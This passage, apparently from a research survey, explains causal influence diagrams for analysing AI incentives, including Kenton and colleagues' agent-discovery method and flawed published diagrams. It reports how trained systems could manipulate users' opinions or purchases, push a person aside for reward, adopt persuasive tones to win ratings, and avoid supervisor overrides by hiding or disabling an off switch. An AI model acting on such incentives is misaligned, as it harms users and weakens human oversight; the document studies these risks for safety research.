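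Whether the diagram needs an arrow from W to V depends on what arrows mean. Under one definition given by Bareinboim and colleagues, an arrow shows that W is an input to V's function, so the diagram needs it. They also define a causal Bayesian network, a graph that has to account only for the probabilities under every possible intervention. Such a network can omit the arrow if the coin is not one of its variables.

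The difference can alter a finding about incentives. Suppose a university flips a coin to decide which of two versions of a test each applicant sits. On version A, members of group 1 always pass and members of group 0 always fail, and on version B the reverse happens. The admissions system observes who passed, but not which version they sat, and is rewarded for admitting exactly those who passed. Each applicant's admission depends on their group, so group has a response incentive. Yet half of each group gets in, and an experiment that changed people's group would not alter the admission rate. If the university replaced the test with a lottery that half of all applicants win, these results would stay the same, but group would have no response incentive.

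Everitt and colleagues connect this incentive to *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that an applicant would have received the same decision if a sensitive attribute had been different. They prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive if and only if every optimal policy violates this requirement. With the two-version test, the violation affects every applicant, even though the admission figures look equal. An auditor who learned which version each applicant sat would see the violation.

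Experiments can therefore confirm a response incentive more easily than they can exclude one. If setting W to a different value changes how often an optimal system makes each decision, its decision must have changed in some cases. If the frequencies stay the same, individual decisions may still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

### When independent noise is not enough

The coin also creates a problem for the control incentive when the decision affects a variable that influences both X and the utility. Suppose a recommender can show either of two posts, and each leaves half of users cheerful and half gloomy. A user's opinion, X, copies their mood, and the user clicks whenever their opinion matches their mood. The two always match, so every user clicks and every policy is optimal.

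To test for a control incentive on opinion, we keep the user's actual mood but give them the opinion they would have had after the other post. If a coin toss alone determines the mood, the other post would have led to the same mood and opinion, so the user still clicks. The nested counterfactual is then 1, the same as the actual utility, and the system has no control incentive. If instead the post and the coin determine the mood together, so that anyone cheered up by one post would have been gloomy after the other, the substituted opinion clashes with the actual mood and nobody clicks. The nested counterfactual is then 0, and the system has a control incentive.

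Both models fit the same graph and have independent noise, and they predict the same result for every experiment that sets posts, moods, opinions or clicks. They differ only in how a user's mood after one post relates to the same user's mood after the other. The calculation depends on that relation because it uses the actual mood on the direct route to clicks and the alternative mood on the route through opinion. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) call a variable used in both ways a *recanting witness*. In a diagram with one, a missing path still rules out the control incentive, but if the path is there, it may be impossible to tell from experiments whether the incentive is present.

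### The dispute over untestable counterfactuals

Dawid, whose functional influence diagrams underlie these incentive definitions, is also a prominent critic of counterfactuals. Dawid's *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000) argues that data can never show how a person's outcome with a treatment relates to the same person's outcome without it, because nobody observes both. A conclusion that depends on this relation comes from the analyst's modelling choices. Someone deciding whether to take the treatment doesn't need to know the relation, because the probabilities of each outcome with and without the treatment are enough. Wang and colleagues describe Dawid's approach as causal reasoning that stays "entirely within the observable world".

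The argument applies especially to claims about AI incentives, which are meant to help predict behaviour. Which policies are optimal depends only on the expected utility of each decision given what the agent observes, and this is a question about interventions. The two models in the mood example have the same optimal policies, so they predict the same behaviour from an optimal system, even though only one of them contains a control incentive. The incentive claim could still matter for a changed system, such as the recommender that gained access to a third post.

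Carey, who helped to develop the incentive definitions, acknowledges the criticism. The thesis lists natural indirect effects among the cross-world quantities that nobody can identify without assumptions that are untestable in principle. Carey still uses such quantities where they are unavoidable, and notes that researchers can often calculate upper and lower bounds on them.

An analyst can also get a definite answer by adding an assumption, but the assumption can be wrong. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) separates trials that researchers could run from assumptions that no trial could check. One such assumption is *monotonicity*, which in medicine means that a treatment harms nobody. In the admissions example, it would mean that belonging to group 1 never turns a pass into a fail. Because both groups pass at the same rate, an analyst who assumed this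 would have to conclude that group makes no difference to any applicant, which is true of the lottery but false of the two-version test.

Others have tried to connect some of these counterfactuals to experiments. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) agrees that no experiment can both treat and not treat the same person. It characterises exactly which counterfactual probabilities can still be derived from experiments, but only by assuming a causal model.

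James Robins and Thomas Richardson propose turning the counterfactual into an intervention that someone could carry out. In their best-known example, they ask what would happen if a smoker switched to nicotine-free cigarettes, instead of what would happen if the smoker somehow had a non-smoker's exposure to nicotine. This treats smoking as two components that act by separate routes. The control incentive has the same structure if we read it as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one of which acts only through X.

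For the recommender, researchers could pair the headline of a neutral post with the text of a polarising one. If headlines affect only clicks and texts affect only opinions, a randomised trial of these mixed posts would measure the nested counterfactual directly, without the cross-world assumption behind the mediation formula. The claim about incentives would also become a prediction about behaviour, that a system able to choose headlines and texts separately would choose the mixed post. However, this approach adds an assumption about how the parts of a post work, and the trial would not measure the nested counterfactual if a polarising text attracted clicks by itself.

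Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions* relates the two sides of the dispute through the kinds of intervention each side uses. One kind corresponds to the questions that Robins's models can answer without cross-world assumptions. A more general kind, which arises in mediation problems like the recommender's, corresponds to the questions that Pearl's models can answer with independent noise.

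Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) asked which counterfactuals researchers can physically sample. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises their idea of *counterfactual randomisation*, in which an experimenter changes the value that a variable passes to some of the variables it affects, while the others receive the original value. With a simulated user, engineers could do this for the recommender's nested counterfactual by feeding the polarising post to the code that updates the user's opinion and the neutral post to the code that decides whether the user clicks. Each run would produce one sample, and the average over many runs should approach 0.42. This is much harder with real people, because the same post normally affects both a person's opinion and whether they click.

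Counterfactual randomisation does not solve the problem of the recanting witness. An experimenter could pass any mood to the code that sets the opinion, but they would need to pass the mood that the same user would have had after the other post. In a simulation, they could find that mood by replaying the run with the same random seed. For a real user, they would have to assume it or report only the range of values consistent with their experimental results.

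## How can experiments test a diagram's arrows and its decision and utility labels?

An experimenter can test an arrow by changing the variable at its tail and checking whether the variable at its head changes too. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, turns this idea into a method for building a whole diagram. From a list of variables, the method uses experiments to find the arrows, identify the decisions and utilities, and determine which of these belong to the same agent. Someone who already has a causal influence diagram can run the same experiments and compare the results with it.

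### Testing for an arrow

To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter sets every other variable to a fixed value, sets W to one value and then another, and compares the resulting distributions of V. If the distributions differ for any two values of W, at any setting of the other variables, the diagram needs the arrow. Kenton and colleagues call this *leave-one-out causal discovery*, because the experimenter controls every variable except V.

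Experimenters can separate direct effects from indirect ones by holding the other variables fixed. The example of the mouse on the ice has three variables: the mouse's choice of left or right (D), its new position (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). Making the mouse choose right instead of left raises the probability that it ends up on the right from 0.25 to 0.75, so there is an arrow from D to X. Placing it on the right instead of the left raises the probability that it gets the cheese from 0.1 to 0.9, so there is an arrow from X to U. But once the experimenter has placed the mouse, its choice makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese, so there is no arrow from D to U.

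The three results show what the mouse's choice affects, but not whether the mouse makes the choice because of those effects. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would give the same results.

### Changing how the environment works

To find that out, Kenton and colleagues add a second node for each variable to represent its *mechanism*, which is how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of U is how the cheese is distributed, and the mechanism of the choice is the mouse's policy. The result is a *mechanised causal graph*. Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable, and an arrow from one mechanism to another means that the second adapts to the first.

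Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms do not respond to one another. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way even if someone would benefit from a different relationship. A learnt policy breaks this assumption because training adjusts the policy based on its consequences.

Changing a mechanism is a pre-policy intervention, as defined earlier, while changing only a variable's value is a post-policy intervention. To test whether the policy adapts to the ice, the experimenter therefore changes the ice in every episode the mouse learns from, waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle, and then works out its new policy from many further episodes.

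With the original ice and cheese, going right succeeds 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30%. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap and a mouse that learns about the change goes left, so there is an arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy. Making the mouse usually slip has the same effect, so there is also an arrow from the ice to the policy. No arrows run the other way, because retraining the mouse changes neither the ice nor the cheese. The clockwork mouse would keep turning right after either change, so its policy would have no incoming arrows.

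A small change can fail to reveal an arrow. If p is the probability that the mouse ends up where it chose and q is the probability that the cheese is on the right, going right succeeds with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

Going right is therefore better when p and q are both above one half or both below it. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the success rate from 70% to 55%, but going right is still better, so the policy does not change. If p were exactly one half, no change to the cheese would alter the policy.

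The invented recommender, whose political posts brought in 4.5 clicks and apolitical posts 2, has the same problem. If political posts stopped stirring people up, they would still bring in 3 clicks, compared with 2 for apolitical posts, so a retrained system would still show political posts. An experimenter who tested only this change might conclude that the policy does not depend on how posts affect opinions. But if apolitical posts stirred up everyone and political posts nobody, apolitical posts would bring in 5 clicks and political posts 3, so the retrained system would switch to apolitical posts.

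### Telling ends from means

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter can show this by removing a variable's effects and checking whether the policy still adapts to that variable's mechanism.

To remove the effects of the mouse's position, the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram, so there is nothing to remove, and the mouse's policy still adapts to where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow a *terminal edge* if it passes both this test and a second one, in which the experimenter removes the effects of the decision.

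In the second test, the mouse ends up on the right 75% of the time whatever it chooses. Moving the cheese changes how often the mouse eats but gives it no reason to choose differently. If the policy still changed when the cheese moved, something other than the consequences of the mouse's choice would have to explain the change, and the edge would not be terminal.

| Change made during training | Success going right | Success going left | Result |
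|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | The mouse goes right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 30% | 70% | The mouse goes left, so an arrow runs from the cheese to the policy |
| Mouse usually slips | 30% | 70% | The mouse goes left, so an arrow runs from the ice to the policy |
| Cheese equally likely on both sides, with either kind of ice | 50% | 50% | The policy ignores the ice, so the arrow from the ice is not terminal |
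| Position ignores the choice, cheese usually on the right | 70% | 70% | Neither choice is better |
| Position ignores the choice, cheese usually on the left | 30% | 30% | The policy ignores the cheese, so the arrow from the cheese is terminal |

The same tests could reveal a mislabelled utility in the recommender. Engineers could train it on simulated users who click at random, regardless of their opinions or the posts they see. A system whose only utility is clicks would no longer adapt to how posts change opinions. If the policy still adapted, perhaps because the reward code contained an unnoticed bonus for strong opinions, opinion would be an end in itself, and a diagram with clicks as the only utility would be wrong.

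### From test results to a labelled diagram

Kenton and colleagues group the tests into two algorithms. Algorithm 1 applies leave-one-out discovery to all the variables, including the mechanisms. It stops with an error if the result is not a mechanised causal graph, for instance because two mechanisms govern the same variable. Otherwise, it looks for terminal edges among the arrows between mechanisms.

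Algorithm 2 turns the result into a diagram by labelling each variable. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism, and a chance node otherwise. Decisions and utilities whose mechanisms are connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from the cheese distribution to the policy, so the mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility and the mouse's position is a chance node. If the graph has no terminal edges, the system has no agents, and the algorithm returns an ordinary causal graph.

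A third algorithm works in the opposite direction. It starts from a diagram and predicts which mechanisms the policy should adapt to. To check a variable V, one adds an imaginary extra cause of V to the diagram. The policy should depend on V's mechanism if that cause would carry information about a utility the decision can affect, even for an agent that already knows its observations and its own decision. One can check this condition on the graph using the d-separation rule. If a retrained policy adapts to a mechanism that the diagram implies is irrelevant, either the diagram is wrong or the system violates one of the method's assumptions.

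### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 1 and 2 recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Paths from decisions to utilities connect each agent's decisions and utilities into a single group, which is separate from every other agent's group and contains at least one of each.
2. Whatever mechanisms the experimenter changes, every agent takes the changes into account and chooses the best policy for every situation it could face, given the other agents' policies.
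3. An agent that has several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
4. Terminal edges point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can replace any variable's mechanism with any deterministic function of its direct causes.

The proof uses the last assumption to create situations in which the agent's goal is easy to see. Along a path from a decision to a utility, the experimenter makes each variable copy the one before it, and makes all other variables independent of the decision. Given a choice between 0 and 1, the agent chooses 1. When the experimenter then reverses the utility's function, the agent chooses 0, which reveals the terminal edge.

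"Discovering Agents" describes its other assumptions as more benign than the one about separate groups, but trained systems could easily violate some of them. For example, when the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up, both policies are equally good, and two training runs may settle on different ones by chance. An experimenter who trained one mouse for each position of the cheese might see the policy change, conclude that the edge was not terminal, and label the choice as a chance node. Training many mice in each condition and comparing how often each policy results would guard against this, but it requires many more training runs. Imperfect training can also hide an arrow, because a policy may fail to adapt even when adapting would improve the result.

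Algorithm 2 identifies decisions by their incoming terminal edges. The theorem rules out false positives partly by assuming that only decisions have such edges, which comes close to assuming the answer. Without the full set of assumptions, the method can still find a decision if the model includes something the agent cares about enough to adapt to, and if the experimenter can make a change that alters the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. But it may also label other variables as decisions.

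*Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as discovering agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The choice of variables can change the decision and utility labels, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a similar argument about agency in general.

### Two cases the method gets wrong

Kenton and colleagues report two kinds of system in which violating the assumption about separate groups produces a wrong diagram. In one, a human and a robot share a utility. The human knows their own preferences, while the robot has to infer them from the human's actions. Algorithm 1 correctly finds how the policies depend on each other and on the utility. But terminal edges connect the shared utility to both policies, so Algorithm 2 assigns all the decisions to a single agent. An analyst studying how the robot might influence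 the human would need a diagram that separates the two. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version might separate such agents by using which policies depend on each other in a cycle.

In the other case, an agent's decision affects its utility only through how someone else responds to its policy. Suppose a manager decides staff bonuses, which come out of another department's budget, and cares only about sales. Paying a bonus does not itself affect sales. But if staff know that the manager rewards hard work, they may work harder, and sales may rise. The diagram has no directed path from the bonus to sales, because the influence runs from the manager's policy to the staff's policy. Algorithm 2 would therefore label both the bonus and sales as chance nodes, and the diagram would not show the manager as an agent.

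Threats, promises and reputations work the same way. The theorem's assumptions about how agents choose policies rule out such strategies, and Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to use them.

### An arrow that leave-one-out discovery misses

Kenton and colleagues' claim that leave-one-out discovery always returns the correct causal graph is false as stated. They say the proof is immediate from their definitions, which require an arrow from W to V whenever V's function depends on W. In the earlier coin example, V's function depends on W, but V's distribution is the same whatever value W takes, so the test misses the arrow.

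*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016), whose treatment of cyclic models Kenton and colleagues follow, contains an almost identical example. The paper distinguishes a variable's *functional parents*, which its function depends on, from its *direct causes*, which can change its distribution when everything else is fixed. In models where no variable depends on itself, every direct cause is a functional parent, but the example shows that a functional parent need not be a direct cause. Leave-one-out discovery finds direct causes, so with perfect data it never adds a false arrow but can miss a true one. Any bias in the coin would reveal W's effect on V. For example, if the coin landed heads 60% of the time, V would be 1 with probability 0.6 when W was 1 and 0.4 when W was 0.

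The theorem about the whole method still appears to hold, because it lets the experimenter replace mechanisms. The experimenter could replace the coin toss with a rule that V copies W, and V would then respond to changes in W. At the university that assigned applicants one of two versions of a test by coin toss, the experimenter would give everyone the same version, which would make the effect of group membership obvious.

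But the experimenter also has to know which replacements the model allows. If the university had used a lottery, replacing it with one version of the test would also make the results depend on group, even though the lottery ignored group. An arrow found this way shows that V depends on W under some permitted mechanism, but not necessarily under the system's actual one. Arrows into policies are safer, because the theorem's agents choose their policies by a fixed rule, without randomness that could hide a dependence.

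### The cost of testing everything

Suppose a system has ten variables with two values each. To find all the arrows into one variable, the experimenter has to try every combination of the other nine variables' values, which is 2⁹ = 512 conditions. Doing this for each variable takes 10 × 512 = 5,120 conditions, and each condition needs enough trials to estimate a probability. With twenty variables, the total exceeds ten million conditions.

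In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' forum post about the paper, Kenton guessed that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow at that rate, and ten variables have only 90 ordered pairs, but each pair may need testing at many settings of the other variables. Kenton also suggested merging variables where testing would take too long. Five variables would need only 80 conditions. Kenton expected merging to usually preserve whether the system contains an agent, but not how many agents it contains or which variables are decisions and utilities.

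Mechanisms take more experiments to test because they have more possible settings. A two-valued variable with one two-valued direct cause can follow any of four deterministic functions, one with two such causes can follow 16, and one with three can follow 256. Even in the mouse example, the mouse's position has four possible functions and the cheese has four, which makes 16 combinations. The mouse's choice matters in only four of these, and testing three well-chosen combinations is enough to find both arrows into the policy. But choosing them requires knowing roughly how the system works.

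Each combination of settings may also require a new training run. If a system had ten mechanisms with two settings each, and only one was a policy, finding every arrow into that policy would take up to 512 runs. Cursor has updated Composer on a five-hour cycle, and even at that pace, 512 runs in sequence would take more than three months. Simulated environments with small agents are much more practical, and Kenton and colleagues mention that experiments in software simulations take few resources.

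With a language model, the experimenter might use the prompt to describe the change instead of retraining the model, as in the earlier case of the delete command. This would test how the model behaves within the conversation, but not how training in a different environment would have shaped its behaviour. If the model's behaviour stayed the same, the experimenter would have to check that the model had understood and believed the description.

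### Cheaper experiments

Experimenters can run fewer experiments by randomising many variables at once. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) prove in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1 experiments are enough to find all the arrows among N variables. Ten variables therefore need at most four experiments, or up to nine if the experimenter can randomise only one variable at a time.

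One way to design the four experiments is to number the variables from 1 to 10 in binary, from 0001 to 1010. Each experiment corresponds to one digit and randomises the variables that have a 1 in that position. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them but not the other. If the two are still associated in that experiment, however the experimenter groups the data by the remaining variables, an arrow runs from the randomised one to the other. If they are not, another of the four experiments shows whether an arrow runs the other way, which this one cannot detect because randomising a variable overrides its usual causes.

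The four experiments randomise three, four, five and five variables, so they involve 8 + 16 + 32 + 32 = 88 combinations of assigned values. This total is not directly comparable with the 5,120 conditions of leave-one-out discovery, because the experimenter also needs extra data to compare cases in which the other variables happen to agree. The result also assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no effects that cancel out exactly, as they do in the coin example.

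When several agents adapt to one another, their mechanisms can form feedback loops. A change to one policy in a loop can eventually affect all the others, which makes it hard to see which policies respond to each other directly. *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* (Mokhtarian, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the largest group of variables that all affect one another has s members, the worst case requires at least s experiments, at least one of which must intervene on s − 1 variables at once. For ten mechanisms, four of which affected one another, the paper's own design would need at most 12 experiments, against a worst-case minimum of four. The experimenter may therefore have to control all but one of the variables in such a group, much as leave-one-out discovery does.

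Hidden common causes are another problem, since two models trained on the same text may have similar policies even though neither adapts to the other. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, allow for both feedback and hidden causes. Part of their method compares what happens when a variable takes a value naturally with what happens when the experimenter sets it. Under their assumptions, the method finds every arrow, and every hidden common cause except those shared by two variables that directly affect each other. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) identifies only a handful of studies on designing experiments for graphs with feedback.

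Analysts who already have a diagram can reduce testing further by checking only the arrows their conclusion depends on. Xu and Zhang describe earlier work that distinguishes verifying a proposed graph from searching for an unknown one, and later work that extends both to a chosen subset of arrows. In the recommender, the path behind the control incentive on opinion has only two arrows, from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks. However, these designs do not show which variables are decisions or utilities. To identify those, the experimenter still has to remove effects and see whether the policy stops adapting.

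### Use on real systems

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use Algorithms 1 and 2 on a real AI system. Kenton and colleagues apply them to small, fully specified examples, where they can work out what the experiments would show. Working through these examples was enough to expose mistakes in earlier diagrams.

Two of the researchers who developed incentive analysis disagreed about how much the lack of a practical procedure matters. Commenting on Kenton and colleagues' post, Carey pointed out that the method works only if someone has already divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms. In a physical system, it may be unclear what counts as a policy. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as one, and concluded that the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to explain how to identify them.

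Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that repeated interaction provides a natural division. If a system repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward, its policy in one round depends on the choices and rewards of earlier rounds. Omitting those earlier events and merging the rounds gives a graph in which the policy depends directly on the rule that generates rewards. Everitt agreed that the formalism depends on the division, but in another comment called the existence of practical algorithms "almost irrelevant", saying that the work's main value was to clarify concepts.

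Some recent research on AI agents uses similar experiments without trying to recover a diagram. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that evaluators should test AI agents as behavioural scientists test other systems, by observing them, disturbing them and interpreting what they do. Their proposals include environments that isolate differences in behaviour and methods for inferring decision strategies from sequences of actions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests whether agents that work through a command line revise their strategy when an assumption about their environment fails partway through a task. This is similar to asking whether the mouse adapts to new ice, but the study does not remove a variable's effects to find out what the agent is adapting for. It also trained some models further, and computing costs limited it to a small set of models and training settings.

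## Where have published diagrams misdescribed the system?

Kenton and colleagues re-examined three diagrams of AI systems. Two omit an influence that the system would learn to exert through training, and the third draws a policy as if it were a single decision.

### A recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues proposed a redesign in which the recommender earns reward for the clicks that a separate model predicts. The prediction depends on the posts and the user's original opinions but not on the user's later opinions, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on them.

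Whether the recommender lacks that incentive depends on where the click model came from, which the diagram does not show. Kenton and colleagues note that engineers commonly train such models on data from past users. Those users' opinions may have changed as they read, and their clicks would reflect the change.

A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) supplies a useful example. A recommender suggests five posts in turn, and after each suggestion the user either clicks or leaves the site. Users click on a cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. The average number of clicks per user is then:

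| Basis for the number of clicks | Five cat posts | Five panda posts |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past users | 0.97 | 2.00 |
| Users whose opinions never change | 0.97 | 0.66 |

A click model that fits the records predicts two clicks for the panda posts, so a recommender trained on its predictions shows pandas. The recommender does this because panda posts change people's opinions. If the posts stopped changing opinions, they would get 0.66 clicks in new records, and a retrained recommender would show cats. Kenton and colleagues represent this dependence with two arrows between mechanisms, one from how users react to posts to how the model predicts clicks, and another from how the model predicts clicks to the policy. They suggest interpreting this path as goal-directed influence on the user.

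Everitt and colleagues probably meant a different click model, since they required it to predict the original user's clicks. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually. With that training, cat posts win by 0.5 to 0.4, which supports the conclusion that the recommender has no incentive to change opinions. But this method removes only the influence of earlier posts. If a post stirs people up before they click on it, as in the invented recommender with political posts, the data still include that influence.

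The same commenter pointed out that learning from only one post per user leaves much less training data, so real systems have to combine clicks from many users. This makes it hard to separate people's original opinions from their influenced ones.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed the intended design into a general method. They call part of an agent's environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate actions could easily harm it. Users' preferences are one example. A *path-specific objective* scores an action by the utility

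$$U_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

where a is the action, π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and Z with the subscript ā is how the delicate part would have developed under a default action ā. The definition of the control incentive uses the same kind of nested counterfactual, but here it is what the agent maximises. The agent's own effect on Z no longer changes its score, so it has no incentive to control Z.

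In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, for a reward of 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path, because it can still respond to the person's position.

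To estimate how Z would have developed, engineers can simulate a policy they trust, apply a rule for how Z normally changes, or assume that Z keeps its current value. Farquhar and colleagues interpret the predicted-clicks design as using the last method, with a frozen model of the user's preferences. The preferences behind the prediction have to stay fixed, and freezing a click model's weights does not ensure this. A model trained on the panda records and then frozen would still predict two clicks.

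Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. The objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and they did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. The method therefore also requires the delicate part of the environment to be *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues say stability seems hard to prove, although an example can show that a system is unstable.

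Carey later redrew the recommender's diagram to show the intended design explicitly. The new diagram adds *inert posts*, which leave opinions unchanged, and the opinions a user would hold after seeing them. The recommender earns reward for the clicks a user with those opinions would make. Carey acknowledges that nobody can observe these hypothetical clicks, so engineers would have to infer them under further assumptions, for example from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour.

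### When the click model finds a substitute

Armstrong and Gorman had already criticised an earlier version of the predicted-clicks design by Carey and colleagues. In their example, a mobile game can match a new player against a stronger opponent who carries either a longsword or a flashy mace. The weapons are equally good, but the mace costs more. Players who lose to the mace overrate it and buy one. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designers reward the system for the purchases a player would make if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

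But players who lose to a mace also learn how to use one. In the data, players who have learned this always overrate maces too, so there are no examples of what a player with the new skill and the old ranking would buy. The system could fit the data equally well by attributing the purchases to the ranking or to the skill. If it attributes them to the skill, resetting the ranking changes nothing, and the system still matches players against the mace.

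The original diagram used a single arrow from the choice of opponent to predicted purchases to represent every effect except the one through the ranking. Drawing the player's skill as a separate variable shows that one of these effects passes through skill. One commenter suggested resetting skill as well, but warned that repeating this for every such variable would make the system less and less able to increase purchases.

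One of the original designers replied that the lack of a control incentive does not rule out influence as a side effect. Armstrong and Gorman thought the problem was more serious, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player. The designer agreed there might be "some interesting subtleties". In the mace example, a player who loses to the mace overrates it regardless of whether the system gained from changing the player's ranking or skill.

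### The actor and the critic

Some reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts the reward each action would bring. Kenton and colleagues model a single step of such a system. The critic outputs Q, a list with one score for each action. The actor chooses an action, A, which affects the state, S, and through it the reward, R. The actor's utility is the critic's score for the chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when that score matches the actual reward.

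In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned incentive analysis because one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the environment. In that diagram, the critic's scores affect its utility only through Y. Neither the state nor the reward is on that path, so the diagram admits no control incentive on either, and the system appears only to make predictions.

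Suppose, though, that the first action brings a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 3. The critic learns to score them 1 and 3, and the actor takes the second action. If engineers swap the effects of the two actions and retrain the system, the scores swap too, and the actor takes the first. The system as a whole learns to bring about whichever state earns more reward. The single-agent diagram doesn't show this because it represents the actor's policy as a fixed fact about the environment, when that policy actually depends on the critic's.

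According to Kenton and colleagues, their algorithms would correctly identify both the actor and the critic as agents. This avoids the false conclusion but does not produce the right one, because the state and the reward are not on the path from the actor's choice to Y either. Looking at each agent separately would therefore still reveal no control incentive on them. Kenton and colleagues say that researchers would need a new concept of incentives that captures the joint influence of several agents. They also offer a coarser diagram, with fewer variables and a single agent, which does admit control incentives on the state and the reward.

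### The agent whose actions a human can override

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt study agents that cannot always carry out the actions they choose, for example because a supervisor overrides them. Their diagram includes the override rule as a variable, with an arrow from it to a decision node that represents the agent's policy.

Langlois and Everitt conclude that an agent trained to maximise reward could have two kinds of incentive to avoid being overridden. It could steer towards situations where the supervisor interferes less, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch. It could also choose a policy that is less likely to trigger an override. Some learning algorithms, including Q-learning, produce policies that act as if there were no overrides. They give these algorithms a separate diagram, which admits neither incentive.

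If the arrow from the override rule is read as an information arrow, the agent appears to know the rule whenever it makes a choice. Langlois and Everitt did not require this, noting that a learning algorithm produces different policies under different override rules even if it never observes the rule directly. But Kenton and colleagues report that the drawing caused some confusion. In their version, the agent observes only the state, and a chance node between its decision and the next state represents the action actually taken. An arrow between mechanisms represents the policy's dependence on the override rule.

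The correction does not remove the incentive to avoid overrides, since taking them into account can still earn more reward. But the two diagrams imply different experimental results. Suppose a supervisor blocks a delivery robot's usual shortcut for a single trip after training. A robot that observed the override rule could choose another route, while one whose policy only adapted to the rule during training would still try the shortcut.

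Langlois and Everitt also allow overrides that depend on the whole policy. For example, a supervisor might inspect a neural network's internal activity and let the agent act only if satisfied. The mechanism that determines the executed action would then depend on the agent's policy, and an ordinary causal influence diagram cannot show that dependence.

### When to trust a missing path

Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis based on the graph alone is reliable only if no mechanism depends on another, except for a decision's policy. The learned click model violates this *independent-mechanisms condition*, and so does the actor in Christiano's diagram. Kenton and colleagues say the recommender example casts doubt on six papers that apply incentive analysis, including those on path-specific objectives and overridden actions. Each paper's conclusions would need checking against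 the condition.

The theorem about missing paths is still true, but it applies to a fixed click model. Changing this user's opinion would not change that model's prediction, even if the model was trained on the panda records. It is a mistake to infer from this that the trained policy does not depend on how posts change people's opinions.

An ordinary diagram can omit a dependence between mechanisms even when its decisions and utilities are correctly identified. The discovery algorithms require only that no terminal edge leads to a non-decision mechanism, and the edge into the click model's mechanism is not terminal. The algorithms could therefore recover the recommender's diagram correctly, but the dependence between mechanisms would disappear when they converted the mechanised graph into an ordinary diagram.

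But a system can violate the condition without having a harmful incentive. Suppose a recommender is trained on a path-specific objective that uses the opinions people would have formed under a trusted default policy. If people started to react differently to the posts that policy would show, those opinions would change, and the recommender might choose different posts after retraining. Its policy would depend on how posts affect opinions, even though it would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinion.

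Kenton and colleagues call the condition "often not an unreasonable assumption", but do not estimate how often it holds. They also expect dependent mechanisms in data about societies and in data that reinforcement learning agents generate during training. User models often learn from data about societies. If engineers also retrain the click model on the recommender's own users, its predictions will depend on the recommender's policy too, because the policy determines which posts those users see.

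Reward models that learn from human ratings can violate the condition in the same way. Suppose a confident tone makes raters more likely to believe a chatbot's answers, and they give higher ratings to answers they believe. A reward model trained on their ratings will give higher scores to a confident tone, and a chatbot trained to maximise those scores will use that tone more. If raters became harder to persuade, a new reward model would score that tone less highly, and the chatbot's policy could change. A diagram with no arrow from the raters' beliefs to the predicted score would not show this dependence.

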